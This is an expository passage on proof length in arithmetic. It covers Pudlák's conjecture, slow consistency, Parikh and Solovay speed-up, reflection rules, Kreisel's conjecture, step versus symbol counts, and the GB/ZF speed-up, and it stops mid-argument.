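### Proving the finite consistency of a stronger theory

T has proofs of polynomial length for its own finite consistency statements. Whether it also has them for T + Con(T) is an open question. Pudlak conjectured in 1986 that it does not: no polynomial bounds the length of the shortest proofs in T of

Con_{T+Con(T)}(n).

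If T + Con(T) is consistent, T proves each of these sentences, because a proof in T can check all the strings. The partial truth definitions give no obvious shortcut here, since T would have to prove that the extra axiom Con(T) is true.

Pudlak's conjecture also implies that NP and coNP differ, and hence that P and NP differ, as Freund and Pakhomov recall. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. If a finite consistency statement is false, a proof of a contradiction in at most n symbols is an easily checked certificate of that. If it is true, none of exponentially many strings is such a proof, and this has no obvious short certificate. Because a proof of the conjecture would settle the famous P versus NP problem, logicians' failure to find one is weak evidence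 against the conjecture.

Pudlak (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, places the conjecture in a family that goes beyond the claim that NP and coNP differ. The idea behind the family is that basic theorems of proof theory should remain true when proof lengths are suitably bounded, so a theory S that is sufficiently weaker than T should have no short proofs of Con_T(n). *An Oracle Separating Conjectures about Incompleteness in the Finite Domain* (2019) shows which of these conjectures imply which others. It also identifies the pairs for which no proof of the implication could still work if programs could freely look up answers to an arbitrary set of questions.

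"Sufficiently weaker" must mean more than lacking an axiom, because Pavel Hrubeš showed that such a theory can still have short proofs of the finite consistency that comes with the axiom. Let T be a finitely axiomatised theory that can code sequences, and suppose that T + Con(T) is consistent. Then there is a true Π1 sentence ψ that T + Con(T) does not prove, although T has polynomial-length proofs of Con_{T+ψ}(n). So if Pudlák's conjecture is true, it is not simply because T does not prove Con(T).

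The conjecture also bears on proofs in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not" without quantifiers. T can be used in two ways to show that a formula is a tautology, meaning true under every assignment of truth values. One can prove in T that the formula is a tautology, or prove the formula in the strongest propositional calculus that T proves sound, if there is one. Jan Krajíček proved that proving tautologies in T is as efficient, up to a polynomial, as using the strongest calculus that T + Con(T) proves sound. Pudlak (2020), in *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories*, connects the conjecture with the question of whether the strongest calculus that T proves sound can match proving tautologies in T. Adding Con(T) may therefore shorten proofs of tautologies as well as proofs about T, but nobody has shown that it must do so by more than a polynomial.

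### Slow consistency

Freund and Pakhomov found a natural consistency axiom for which the answer is the opposite of what Pudlak expects for Con(T). They work with PA, and their axiom is weaker than Con(PA). Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann introduced this weaker axiom in 2013.

Let IΣ_x be the part of PA that allows induction only for formulas with at most x alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with "some". Any proof in PA uses finitely many induction axioms and so fits into one of these fragments. Con(PA) is therefore equivalent to the statement that IΣ_x is consistent for every x. The slow consistency statement, Con*(PA), adds a condition:

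for every x, if F_ε0(x) has a value, then IΣ_x is consistent.

F_ε0(x) always has a value, so the condition excludes nothing. But PA cannot prove this, which makes Con*(PA) weaker than Con(PA). PA does not prove Con*(PA), and PA + Con*(PA) does not prove Con(PA). One can also read Con*(PA) as the ordinary consistency statement for PA with its axioms listed extremely slowly, so that the induction axioms of IΣ_n appear only at step F_ε0(n). To reach Con(PA) by adding slow consistency statements, one has to repeat the step ε0 times, where ε0 is the infinite ordinal that F_ε0 is named after.

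Freund and Pakhomov's theorem is that PA has proofs of

Con_{PA+Con*(PA)}(n)

whose length is polynomial in n. Their proof has two parts. First, already the fragment IΣ1 proves that, for every x, if F_ε0(x) has a value, then PA + Con*(PA) has no contradiction of at most x symbols. The argument turns a supposed contradiction into an infinite proof tree, which finite codes can describe, and follows a path through it. Each point on the path carries a number that never increases, and whenever the number stays the same, an ordinal attached to the point decreases. Such a path has to end, yet the construction always extends it, so there was no contradiction to begin with. The value of F_ε0 guarantees that the number at the start of the path exists. Once IΣ1 has proved the general statement, putting in a particular n costs about log n symbols.

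Secondly, PA has to prove that F_ε0(n) has a value. Computing the value is infeasible, since F_ε0(1) is already greater than F_ω(7). The proof can instead use transfinite induction, which shows that a property holds of all ordinals below some limit if it holds of each one whenever it holds of all smaller ones. For F_ε0(n) the limit is an exponential tower of n + 1 copies of ω, the first infinite ordinal. Gerhard Gentzen had shown that induction up to α for a more complicated property gives induction up to ω^α for the original one. The formula for the more complicated property contains the original formula twice, so n repetitions of this step would produce a formula of exponential length. Ferrante and Rackoff's device again reduces the two occurrences to one, which makes the length of the proofs polynomial in n. These short proofs need the full strength of PA, because any proof in IΣ_n that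 F_ε0(n) has a value is extremely long.

The theorem remains true for a stronger axiom, a slow form of uniform reflection for sentences of the form "for every x there is a y". Adding this axiom to PA makes it possible to prove the totality of a function that grows faster than every provably total function of PA. Hrubeš's Π1 sentences never add such a function. So PA can have short proofs of finite consistency even for a theory that proves more functions total than PA does.

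The method fails for ordinary consistency. Suppose PA could prove that, whenever F_ε0(x) has a value, PA + Con(PA) has no contradiction of at most x symbols. PA also proves that, for each x, PA proves that F_ε0(x) has a value. PA would then prove that every finite consistency statement for PA + Con(PA) is provable in PA. But if PA is consistent, every finite consistency statement it proves is true, because PA refutes any false one by exhibiting the contradiction. PA + Con(PA) would therefore prove its own consistency, which would contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA might still have short proofs of Con_{PA+Con(PA)}(n) of some other kind, so Pudlak's conjecture remains open.

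## Short proofs that a sentence is provable, and the reflection rule

PA needs an enormous proof to establish Con_PA(n) when n is large, yet it has a very short proof that such a proof exists. In 1971 Rohit Parikh showed how large the difference can be between proving a sentence and proving that it is provable. For every primitive recursive function g, T has a theorem φ with

‖φ‖_T > g(‖Prov_T(⌜φ⌝)‖_T).

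A primitive recursive function is one that a program can compute using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start. The tower function is an example, and F_ω outgrows all such functions. In *Polynomially and superexponentially shorter proofs in fragments of arithmetic* (1992), Franco Montagna states the theorem for any consistent theory T that extends PA and whose axioms a program can list.

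According to Buss's *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, the theorem was a side topic in a paper better known for its treatment of feasible numbers. Parikh measured a proof by its code, which is roughly exponential in the number of symbols. Since g can be any primitive recursive function, the theorem also holds when proofs are measured by their number of symbols.

### Solovay's example

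In 2007 Rob Arthan asked on a mailing list whether a reflection rule, which some proof-checking programs include, could shorten proofs by any given factor. Solovay (2007) replied in *Reflection Principles and Proof Speed-up* with an example that he calls well known.

Let J(0) = 0 and J(n + 1) = 2^J(n). This is the tower function shifted by one place, so J(1000) is a stack of 999 twos. By self-reference there is a sentence Φ that states

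"no proof of Φ in PA has a code below J(1000)".

PA can prove that Φ is provable. The proof first shows by induction that J has a value for every input, so J(1000) exists. It then splits into two cases.

- Some number below J(1000) is the code of a proof of Φ. Then PA proves Φ.
- No number below J(1000) is the code of a proof of Φ. Then a check of all these numbers confirms this, and a record of the check yields a proof in PA that Φ has no proof with a code below J(1000). That is exactly what Φ states, so PA proves Φ.

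Solovay estimates that the proof obtained from the check would have a code slightly above J(1001), and certainly below J(1010). But PA only has to show that the check would succeed and yield a proof, without carrying it out. This argument by cases has a proof with a code below J(10). That limit is very generous, since any proof that takes fewer than 2^65,536 binary digits to write has a code below J(7).

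No proof of Φ itself has a code below J(1000), because PA could verify such a proof and thereby refute Φ, which would make PA inconsistent. So Φ is true, and its shortest proof has roughly J(999) symbols or more.

This last argument assumes that PA is consistent, so it gives a short proof of Φ in PA + Con(PA) but not in PA. PA's short proof that Φ is provable does not show which of the two cases holds, and showing that would amount to proving or refuting Φ.

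### Every function that PA proves total

Solovay needs only that PA proves J total. Let f be any increasing function that PA proves total, and for each number k let Φ_k state that no proof of Φ_k in PA has fewer than f(k) symbols. The argument by cases again shows that Φ_k is provable. Since k appears in this argument only as a binary numeral, PA proves in fewer than k symbols that Φ_k is provable, once k is large enough, while every proof of Φ_k itself has at least f(k) symbols. This extends Parikh's theorem from primitive recursive functions to every provably total function of PA, including F_ω.

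The finite consistency statements have the same property. Pudlak shows that T can prove "T proves Con_T(f(n))" in about log n symbols whenever T proves f total. The proof in T has two cases. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything. If T is consistent, then for each number y, checking all strings of at most y symbols finds no contradiction, and the record of this check is a proof of Con_T(y). When f is the tower function and n is 5, a proof of Con_T(f(5)) in T needs about 2^65,504 symbols, by the lower bound given earlier. T's proof that this proof exists contains little more than the numeral 5 and a fixed argument.

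Parikh also considered repeated provability, as Buss reports. Let T be Σ1-sound, and modify Solovay's sentence so that Ψ states that no proof of Prov_T(⌜Ψ⌝) in T has fewer than f(k) symbols. The same two cases give a short proof that T proves "T proves Ψ". If "T proves Ψ" itself had a proof in T with fewer than f(k) symbols, T could verify this and refute Ψ. T would then prove that both Ψ and ¬Ψ are provable in T, and so prove its own inconsistency, which a Σ1-sound theory does not do. Every proof of "T proves Ψ" in T therefore has at least f(k) symbols.

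Any proof of φ in T can be turned into a proof in T that φ is provable, and the number of symbols in the new proof is polynomial in the length of the original, so there is no comparable gap in the other direction.

### A sentence that states its own gap

Solovay's argument requires an estimate of the length of the short proof. Parikh's approach, as Montagna describes it, avoids this by using a sentence that states roughly that Parikh's inequality holds for itself. Let g be a non-decreasing function that T proves total, and let A state

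"some x is the code of a proof of Prov_T(⌜A⌝), and no proof of A has a code of at most g(x)".

T can show that if it proves Prov_T(⌜A⌝), then it proves A. Let x be the code of a proof of Prov_T(⌜A⌝). If some proof of A has a code of at most g(x), then T proves A. If none does, then A is true, and T proves A because A is a Σ1 sentence. T has therefore proved

Prov_T(⌜Prov_T(⌜A⌝)⌝) → Prov_T(⌜A⌝).

Löb's theorem, applied to the sentence Prov_T(⌜A⌝), shows that T proves Prov_T(⌜A⌝). Let m be the smallest code of a T-proof of this sentence. The two cases just considered, with m in place of x, show that A itself is a theorem of T.

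Suppose A had a proof with a code of at most g(m). Every proof of Prov_T(⌜A⌝) has a code x of at least m, so g(x) is at least g(m). T could prove all this, and so would prove ¬A as well as A. Since T is consistent, the shortest proof of A must have a code above g(m).

This argument does not require T to be Σ1-sound, so Parikh's theorem also holds for PA + ¬Con(PA), where adding the reflection rule leads to a contradiction.

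Any sentence that T proves equivalent to this statement about itself is a theorem of T. De Jongh and Montagna (1989), in *Much Shorter Proofs*, investigated when this happens in general. They considered sentences p equivalent to

"some x is the code of a proof of B, and no proof of C has a code of at most g(x)",

where B and C are built from p with logical connectives and the phrase "it is provable that". They characterised the pairs B and C for which every such p is provable, whatever provably total function g is. Their base theory is primitive recursive arithmetic, which is much weaker than PA. Parikh's case has "p is provable" as B and p as C. If we exchange the two, p states that it has a proof much shorter than any proof that it is provable. T refutes this p once g grows fast enough, because a proof of p quickly gives a proof that p is provable. Carbone and Montagna (1990), in *Much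 shorter proofs*, continued this work in a logic with two modal operators.

### What the reflection rule saves

The reflection rule turns a proof that φ is provable into a proof of φ by adding one line. With the rule, PA can prove Solovay's Φ almost as briefly as it proves that Φ is provable. So although the rule adds no theorems to a Σ1-sound T, it gives speed-up over T by every function that T proves total.

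There is still a computable limit to how much the rule can shorten proofs. Every sentence proved with the rule is also a theorem of T, so a program can take each proof of at most n symbols that uses the rule and search for a proof in T of the same conclusion. The length of the longest proof it finds in T is a computable function of n. T cannot prove this function total, because it outgrows every function that T does prove total. Kolmakov and Beklemishev (2018), in *Axiomatizing provable n-provability*, describe this for PA as a speed-up that is not provably recursive.

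Adding Con(T) as an axiom, by contrast, gives speed-up over T beyond every computable function. T + Con(T) also has such speed-up over T with the reflection rule. If a computable function bounded that speed-up, combining it with the computable bound on the rule's speed-up over T would give a computable bound on the speed-up of T + Con(T) over T, and none exists.

PA cannot prove that the rule adds no theorems to it, as Henk and Pakhomov note. Suppose it could. PA knows that if it proves "PA proves 0 = 1", then one use of the rule yields 0 = 1. So PA would prove

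Prov_PA(⌜Prov_PA(⌜0 = 1⌝)⌝) → Prov_PA(⌜0 = 1⌝).

By Löb's theorem it would then prove its own inconsistency, which is false because PA is Σ1-sound.

PA proves this equivalence: φ has a proof with the rule exactly when, for some n, PA proves φ preceded by n copies of "PA proves that". Per Lindström used the equivalence in *On Parikh Provability* (2006) to work out which general laws PA can prove about ordinary provability and provability with the rule together. He also showed that a program can decide whether a proposed law is one of them.

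### Why the rule does not become the axiom

The reflection axioms can do everything the rule can. If a proof uses the rule to pass from Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) to φ, one can insert the local reflection axiom Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ and apply modus ponens instead. This lengthens the proof only slightly. One might hope to go the other way and derive the axioms from the rule. For 0 = 1 the attempt looks like this:

1. Suppose that T proves 0 = 1.
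2. By the reflection rule, 0 = 1.
3. So if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1.

Line 2 misuses the rule, because line 1 is only a supposition. By Löb's theorem, T can prove line 3 only if it proves 0 = 1. A Σ1-sound T does not prove 0 = 1, and adding the rule to such a T yields no new theorems, so no correct use of the rule leads to line 3.

We could change the rule so that it also applies to suppositions. If "provable" still means provable in T without the rule, the result is T + local reflection. If "provable" means provable in the new system, then the new system proves "if φ is provable in the new system, then φ" for every φ. It therefore proves every φ, including 0 = 1, by Löb's theorem.

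### A rule that does add theorems

Whether a reflection rule adds theorems depends on the notion of provability it uses. Kolmakov and Beklemishev study 1-provability, where a sentence φ is 1-provable in PA if it follows from PA together with all true Π1 sentences. PA proves that Con(PA) is 1-provable, again by considering two cases. If PA is inconsistent, it proves every sentence. If PA is consistent, Con(PA) is a true Π1 sentence, so it is one of the extra assumptions. Adding to PA a rule that infers φ from "φ is 1-provable" would therefore make Con(PA) a theorem.

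Kolmakov and Beklemishev determine exactly which sentences PA proves to be 1-provable. These sentences are the theorems of the theory built by adding local reflection to PA, then adding local reflection for the resulting theory, and so on through all the ordinals below ε0.

For elementary arithmetic, a single round of local reflection is enough: the sentences that it proves to be 1-provable are exactly the theorems of elementary arithmetic with its local reflection axioms. But axioms that yield the same theorems as an inference rule need not yield equally short proofs. For each n, elementary arithmetic proves a certain sentence to be 1-provable in a number of symbols polynomial in n, while the length of that sentence's shortest proof from the local reflection axioms grows non-elementarily in n. The sentence is a finite consistency statement, up to the nth value of the tower function, for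 the theory obtained from elementary arithmetic by adding its consistency, then the consistency of the result, and so on through every finite stage.

### Weaker theories and simpler sentences

Montagna's 1992 paper concerns polynomial and superexponential gaps in fragments of PA. One such fragment, IΔ0 + Ω1, restricts induction as elementary arithmetic does, but instead of exponentiation it has only an axiom that x^(log y) always has a value. It cannot prove that 2^x has a value for every x.

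A sentence like Parikh's A can give at most a polynomial gap in the number of symbols here, because g has to be provably total. In this theory, such functions grow no faster than repeated applications of x^(log x), and increasing the code of a proof from x to x^(log x) roughly squares the number of symbols.

A much simpler sentence gives a far larger gap. Petr Hájek, Montagna and Pudlák found it in their 1993 paper *Abbreviating proofs using metamathematical rules*, and Pudlak reports the bounds. Let t be the tower function, and let E_n state that a stack of t(n) twos has a value. If T is IΔ0 + Ω1, then

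- T proves "T proves E_n" in a number of symbols polynomial in n, and
- every proof of E_n in T has a number of symbols at least of the order of t(n).

The short proof is possible because, for each m, T can prove that a stack of m twos has a value, using a number of symbols polynomial in m. T cannot prove this for all m at once, but it can describe these proofs in general and then take t(n) as m. This only requires proving that t(n) and slightly larger numbers exist, which takes a number of symbols polynomial in n.

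When n is 5, t(n) is 2^65,536, so E_5 states that a stack of 2^65,536 twos has a value, and its shortest proof has at least on the order of 2^65,536 symbols. Unlike Solovay's Φ, E_n does not refer to proofs, so the reflection rule can also enormously shorten proofs of simple statements about numbers, at least in weak theories.

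## Counting symbols and counting inference steps

So far, proof length has meant the number of symbols. Counting steps instead changes how large a speed-up can be. For any number k, only finitely many strings have at most k symbols, so only finitely many sentences have proofs that short. But infinitely many sentences have proofs of a single step. Every instance of an axiom scheme such as

A → (B → A)

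is an axiom, however long the formulas A and B are.

Suppose that S is stronger than T. S can prove only finitely many theorems of T in at most k symbols, so the lengths of their shortest proofs in T have a maximum. This maximum may grow with k faster than any computable function. If proofs are measured in steps instead, there may be no maximum. S has unbounded speed-up over T if, for some fixed k, S proves infinitely many theorems of T in at most k steps each, but no fixed number of steps is enough to prove them all in T. In that case, no function of the step count in S, computable or not, bounds the step count in T.

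### Gödel's claim about higher orders

The variables of PA range over numbers only. Second-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of numbers, with axioms under which every formula defines a set. Third-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of sets of numbers, and so on. Let A_n be arithmetic of order n, so that A_1 is PA. A_{n+1} proves Con(A_n), because its extra variables make it possible to define truth for the formulas of A_n.

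Gödel claimed in 1936 that, for every computable function g and every n, some theorem of A_n has a proof of length k in A_{n+1} but no proof in A_n shorter than g(k). Buss takes "length" to mean the number of steps. Krajíček (1989), in *On the Number of Steps in Proofs*, finds Gödel's paper unclear on this point and reports that the logician Georg Kreisel told him Gödel had meant the number of symbols. Both versions are true, but the one for steps took longer to prove.

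The proofs by Mostowski and by Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski apply when proof length is counted in symbols. For length counted in inference steps, Parikh (1973), in *Some results on the length of proofs*, proved the claim for second-order arithmetic over PA and later extended it to every order. Krajíček found a different proof for all orders. Parikh and Krajíček both used a language in which addition and multiplication are relations rather than functions. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave what he describes as the first publicly known proof for the usual language, where + and × are function symbols.

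### Parikh's argument

In Parikh's language the only function symbol is S. Instead of the term x + y, there is a relation that holds of x, y and z when z is their sum. Every term is therefore 0 or a variable, preceded by some number of S's. For PA in this language, Parikh proved that

if A(0), A(1), A(2), … all have proofs of at most k steps, for one fixed k, then PA proves ∀x A(x).

Infinitely many proofs have at most k steps, so Parikh looked at proof skeletons. A skeleton records which axiom scheme or rule justifies each line, and which earlier lines the rule uses, but leaves out the formulas. Only finitely many skeletons have at most k lines.

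The schemes and rules in a skeleton determine the connectives and quantifiers of the formulas that fit it, leaving only the number of S's in each term to find. These numbers must satisfy linear equations. For example, if a rule substitutes a term with p S's for the variable in a term with q S's, the result has p + q S's. Presburger arithmetic can therefore express the statement "A(n) has a proof with this skeleton". Buss notes that, as a result, for any formula A(x) and any k, the numbers n for which A(n) has a proof of at most k steps form a finite set together with finitely many arithmetic progressions.

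Suppose that every A(n) has a proof of at most k steps. This is a true sentence of Presburger arithmetic, which proves every truth in its language, so PA proves it too. The skeletons also limit the depth of the formulas needed in the proofs, so PA can use a partial truth definition to show that proofs using only formulas within that limit have true conclusions. PA therefore proves ∀x A(x).

Unbounded speed-up follows. Second-order arithmetic proves ∀x Con_PA(x) and derives each Con_PA(n) from it in the same number of steps. If some fixed number of steps were also enough in PA, PA would prove ∀x Con_PA(x), which is Con(PA).

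Krajíček starts from the lower bounds on symbols instead. He shows that if the language has at most one function symbol, and that symbol takes a single argument, a k-step proof of B can be replaced by one with at most

2^(2^(c(k + |B|)))

symbols, for some constant c. Let f be the tower function. A_n needs at least f(m)^ε symbols to prove that it has no contradiction of at most f(m) symbols. Taking logarithms twice removes only two levels from the tower, so the number of steps must still grow about as fast as f(m − 2). A_{n+1} proves all these sentences in a constant number of steps.

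### Buss's theorem

Neither argument carries over to the usual language. When + and × are function symbols, terms can branch, and the conditions on them are no longer linear equations. Warren Goldfarb proved in 1981 that no program can solve the general problem of finding terms that satisfy such conditions. Krajíček's paper leaves open whether any computable function bounds the number of symbols in terms of the number of steps for systems of this kind. A proof of Con_T(n) must have many symbols, but it might have only a few very long lines.

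Friedman's lower bound for Con_T(n) does not carry over to counting steps either. It relies on T being able to confirm a proof of m symbols with a proof whose length depends only on m. But a proof of m steps can have any number of symbols, and T may need more steps to confirm it as that number grows. Buss therefore remarks that finite consistency statements do not seem to work when length is measured in steps.

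His theorem is that for every n there are Π1 sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, …, all provable in A_n, such that

- for some k, A_{n+1} proves every φ_j in at most k steps, and
- for no k does A_n prove every φ_j in at most k steps.

The sentences refer to the lengths of their own proofs. Let φ_j state

"no proof of φ_j in A_n has at most j steps".

If φ_j had a proof in A_n of at most j steps, A_n could verify that proof and so refute φ_j, as with Solovay's Φ. Every proof of φ_j in A_n therefore has more than j steps.

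Since A_{n+1} proves Con(A_n), this argument can be carried out in A_{n+1} for all j at once and then applied to a particular number. For the number of steps to stay constant, the sentences φ_j must differ only in a numeral. Buss ensures this with a theorem of Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich, which turns any computable search into a search for whole-number solutions of a polynomial equation. Each φ_j then states that such an equation has no solution, and only one number in the equation changes with j.

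A_n proves φ_j by contradiction, since there are infinitely many proofs of at most j steps and they cannot all be checked. If φ_j had a proof of at most j steps, it would also have one of limited depth, and A_n can prove that such proofs have true conclusions. So φ_j would be true, which means it would have no proof of at most j steps, a contradiction.

The theorem holds for a wide range of calculi, including those that accept every tautology as an axiom. Buss also gives a second proof, which avoids self-reference and is loosely based on a method of Statman's.

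### Unbounded speed-up on tautologies

Statman (1981), in *Speed-up by theories with infinite models*, showed that adding an undecided sentence to a theory T can give unbounded speed-up even for theorems that need none of T's own axioms. Suppose that finitely many axiom schemes define T, that T neither proves nor refutes A, and that T + ¬A has an infinite model. Then T + A has unbounded speed-up over T for substitution instances of tautologies, which are the sentences obtained by replacing a tautology's letters with formulas. The infinite-model condition always holds when T contains basic arithmetic, because such a theory has only infinite models. Pudlak gives a version, improved by Buss, that assumes only that T + ¬A is consistent, but in which the theorems with shorter proofs need not be tautologies.

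Krajíček's work on depth leads to a simple example. Let N_n be the sentence "if 0 = 0 then 0 = 0" with 2n negation signs in front, and consider

A ∨ N_n.

T + A proves A ∨ N_n in three steps, as in the theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski. Suppose T could prove it in m steps for every n. The schemes and rules used in m steps fix the form of the formulas only down to a depth proportional to m. Below that depth, replacing a subformula throughout the proof with any other closed formula still gives a proof. When n is large enough, the inner part of N_n lies below that depth, and we can choose a replacement that makes N_n refutable. T would then prove A, which it does not, so the number of steps T needs for A ∨ N_n must grow in proportion to n.

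If Con(A_n) is the new axiom, Statman's theorem gives unbounded speed-up of A_{n+1} over A_n. However, the theorems concerned have no mathematical interest, and whether their proofs are long depends on the choice of calculus. If every tautology is an axiom, each of these theorems has a one-step proof. The speed-up in Buss's theorem still holds under this change.

### Kreisel's conjecture

Parikh's theorem is a special case of a conjecture by Kreisel, which Harvey Friedman included in his 1975 list of 102 open problems in logic. In its usual form it concerns PA with + and × as function symbols:

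if, for some fixed k, PA proves every A(n) in at most k steps, then PA proves ∀x A(x).

Here the numeral for n is the traditional one, with n copies of the successor symbol S. *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture* (Cavagnetto, 2005) explains the idea behind the conjecture. When n is large, a proof with few steps cannot use all the information in the numeral for n, so the same proof should work for other numbers too.

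Pudlak describes Matthias Baaz's observation connecting Kreisel's conjecture with speed-up. Suppose the conjecture holds for T, and let A(x) be any formula for which T proves each A(n) but not ∀x A(x). Adding ∀x A(x) as an axiom gives a proof of every A(n) in a constant number of steps. T alone has no such constant bound, since by the conjecture it would then prove ∀x A(x). So if the conjecture holds for PA in its usual form, Con(PA) gives unbounded speed-up on the finite consistency statements, not just on specially built sentences.

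The conjecture is sensitive to how one writes down the axioms. Suppose we add every true equation between numerals of the form

n + m = k  or  n × m = k

as an axiom of PA. PA proves all of these already, so it gains no new theorems. But it can now prove every Con_PA(n) in a bounded number of steps. Con_PA(n) follows by a fixed argument from the existence of a complete record of a search that finds no contradiction of at most n symbols. By the theorem on polynomial equations, such a record exists exactly when a certain equation, with n as one of its numbers, has a solution. A proof can give the solution in numerals and then work out both sides. This takes a fixed number of additions and multiplications, and each is now a single axiom. The numerals are gigantic, but they do not affect the step count. Since PA does not prove ∀x Con_PA(x), Kreisel's conjecture is false for this list of axioms.

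William Craig's method makes the dependence on the axioms even more extreme. For each theorem B of PA, let the axiom be "B, and m = m", where m is the code of a proof of B in PA. A program can recognise these axioms by decoding m and checking the proof. Every theorem follows from its axiom in a constant number of steps. These proofs are not short when measured in symbols, because the numeral for m is at least about as long as the proof it codes. Results on steps therefore generally assume a theory defined by finitely many schemes and rules. The true sums and products are not given by finitely many schemes of the usual kind either.

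Even among ordinary axiomatisations, the known answers differ:

| Formalisation | Kreisel's conjecture |
|---|---|
| PA with addition and multiplication as relations | true |
| Finitely many axioms of arithmetic, under a weak extra condition | true |
| PA with the minimality principle and axioms of identity | true |
| PA with every true sum and product as an axiom | false |
| PA with induction and the usual function symbols | open |

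Tohru Miyatake proved the result for finitely many axioms in 1980. PA has the same theorems if induction is replaced by the minimality principle, which says that if some number has a property then there is a least such number. Hrubeš (2008), in *Kreisel's Conjecture with minimality principle*, proved the conjecture for this version of PA, whatever function symbols its language has. He also showed that if infinitely many instances of A(x) have proofs within a fixed number of steps, then this version proves A(x) for all x above some number. It therefore cannot derive all the induction axioms in a bounded number of steps. Translating a proof from one version to the other can add any number of steps, so his proof does not settle the conjecture for the usual version.

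In *k-Provability in PA* (2021), Santos and Kahle still describe Kreisel's conjecture as open. In *Variants of Kreisel's Conjecture on a New Notion of Provability* (2021), they replace the fixed number of steps with a limit on the code of the proof, computed from the sentence to be proved. For a suitable limit, they find a sentence φ such that T proves within the limit that the reflection axiom for φ is provable, but has no proof of φ within the limit.

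Buss also asks how many steps T needs to prove that no proof in T of at most n steps ends in a contradiction. The answer is unknown for the usual theories. T can prove this sentence in a number of symbols polynomial in n, even though it concerns infinitely many proofs. A lower bound of n^ε steps would match the lower bound for symbols, but it fails for formalisations that take all true sums and products as axioms.

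### How steps, depth and symbols are related

Each step contains at least one symbol, so a lower bound on steps is also a lower bound on symbols. Every proof of Buss's φ_j in A_n has more than j steps, and therefore more than j symbols. In A_{n+1}, φ_j has a proof with only about log j symbols if numerals are written in binary, so the saving in symbols is also at least exponential.

Depth is easier to control than the number of symbols. Krajíček proved that if B has a proof of k steps, it has one of k steps in which no formula is deeper than

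c × k + the depth of B,

where the constant c depends only on the axioms and rules. He used a combinatorial principle found by Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington to show that this linear bound is essentially the best possible. PH(k) states that for any x, u and v there is a number y with the following property. However one colours the (k + 1)-element subsets of {x, …, y} with v colours, some set H of these numbers has all its (k + 1)-element subsets in one colour. H must also have at least u elements, and at least as many elements as its smallest member. PA proves PH(k) for each k, but it does not prove that PH(k) holds for all k.

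Paris had shown that induction for formulas with k alternating blocks of quantifiers is not enough to prove PH(k). Any proof of PH(k) in PA must therefore contain a formula of depth greater than k, and by Krajíček's bound it must have at least a constant multiple of k steps. He also found proofs that match this bound up to a constant factor. If we add "PH(k) holds for every k" to PA as an axiom, each instance can be proved in a constant number of steps. The speed-up is therefore unbounded, even for sentences in the usual language that do not mention proofs.

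If the shortest proof of a theorem of bounded depth has N symbols, the formulas in that proof have depth at most on the order of √N. Pudlák used this bound for the special case of Con_T(n). Krajíček shows that no general bound can be smaller than about √N / log N, because otherwise T could prove Con_T(n) in fewer symbols than Pudlák's lower bound allows.

Converting a bound on steps into a bound on symbols is hardest, because of the terms. For pure first-order logic, without arithmetical axiom schemes, Pudlak reports that a theorem with a proof of n steps has a proof whose number of symbols is bounded by a primitive recursive function of the theorem and n. That proof may have more steps than the original. Buss proved in 1991 that, for one version of Gentzen's sequent calculus, no program can decide whether a given statement has a proof of at most n steps, so it is not always possible to minimise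 steps and symbols in the same proof. For PA in Parikh's language, a program can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n steps.

### The cost of checking a proof

A program that checks a proof has to read all of it, so the number of symbols is the measure that tracks checking time. This is why Pudlak compares proof size to running time. A program's memory corresponds to the size of the smallest blackboard on which one could present the proof, with each lemma kept there until its last use.

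Counting steps can greatly underestimate the work. When n is 2^1000, the three-step proof of A ∨ N_n has more than 10^301 symbols, because the theorem itself is that long. The proofs of Con_PA(n) from true sums and products have a bounded number of steps, but their numerals are too long for any computer to store once n is moderately large.

In propositional logic the two measures are closer. Pudlak notes that the number of steps in a proof equals, up to a polynomial, the number of symbols in a proof that may introduce single letters to abbreviate long formulas. So if the theorem is not too long, the step count is a reasonable guide to how long a proof takes to check in a system that allows such abbreviations.

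In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel measured proof length in symbols. He asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a formula of first-order logic has a proof of at most n symbols. Trying every string answers the question but takes exponential time. Gödel thought it possible that the time needed grows only in proportion to n or n², and wrote that this would have "consequences of the greatest importance". A machine could then take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Buss points out that such slow growth would also imply that P equals NP.

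Gödel stated that the time needed to decide whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols must grow at least in proportion to n, and Buss published a proof of this in 1995. The proof uses a formula stating that a given machine does not accept that same formula within a certain time proportional to n. If the machine were fast enough to contradict Gödel's bound, the formula would be true and would have a proof of at most n symbols, but the machine would fail to accept it.

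## Shorter proofs without new theorems

A stronger system can shorten proofs enormously even if it proves nothing new about the original theory's subject. The reflection rule does this for Σ1-sound theories, and a conservative extension does it by enriching the language. The standard example of such an extension is Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB), which adds classes to Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) but proves no new theorems about sets. Pudlak showed in 1986 that there is a sequence of sentences about sets whose nth member has a proof in GB of length polynomial in n, while the length of its shortest proof in ZF grows like the tower function.

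As with the reflection rule, these savings have a computable bound, because ZF proves every sentence about sets that GB proves.

### Classes that record truth

In GB, every formula whose quantifiers range only over sets defines a class, and the formula may mention other classes. This allows GB to treat truth differently from ZF. ZF has a truth definition for formulas of each depth d, but the definition is a different formula for each d and gets longer as d grows. In GB, a class can hold the same information. Let J(x) be the formula

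"some class S records which formulas about sets, of depth at most x, are true of which sets".

S must satisfy Tarski's conditions to be a correct record. These are the rules that determine the truth of a formula from the truth of its parts. The depth x is now a variable, so a single formula J covers every depth.

GB proves J(0), since formulas of depth 0 only concern membership and equality. It also proves that J(x) implies J(x + 1). Given a record S for depth x, Tarski's conditions define which formulas of depth x + 1 are true. This definition quantifies only over sets, so the extended record is again a class. If J holds of a number, it also holds of every smaller one. Logicians call a formula with these three properties a definable initial segment, or a cut.

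GB has induction only for classes, and the numbers that satisfy J need not form a class, because J contains a quantifier over classes. Induction in GB therefore does not show that J holds of every number.

GB can still use J to prove a limited form of ZF's consistency:

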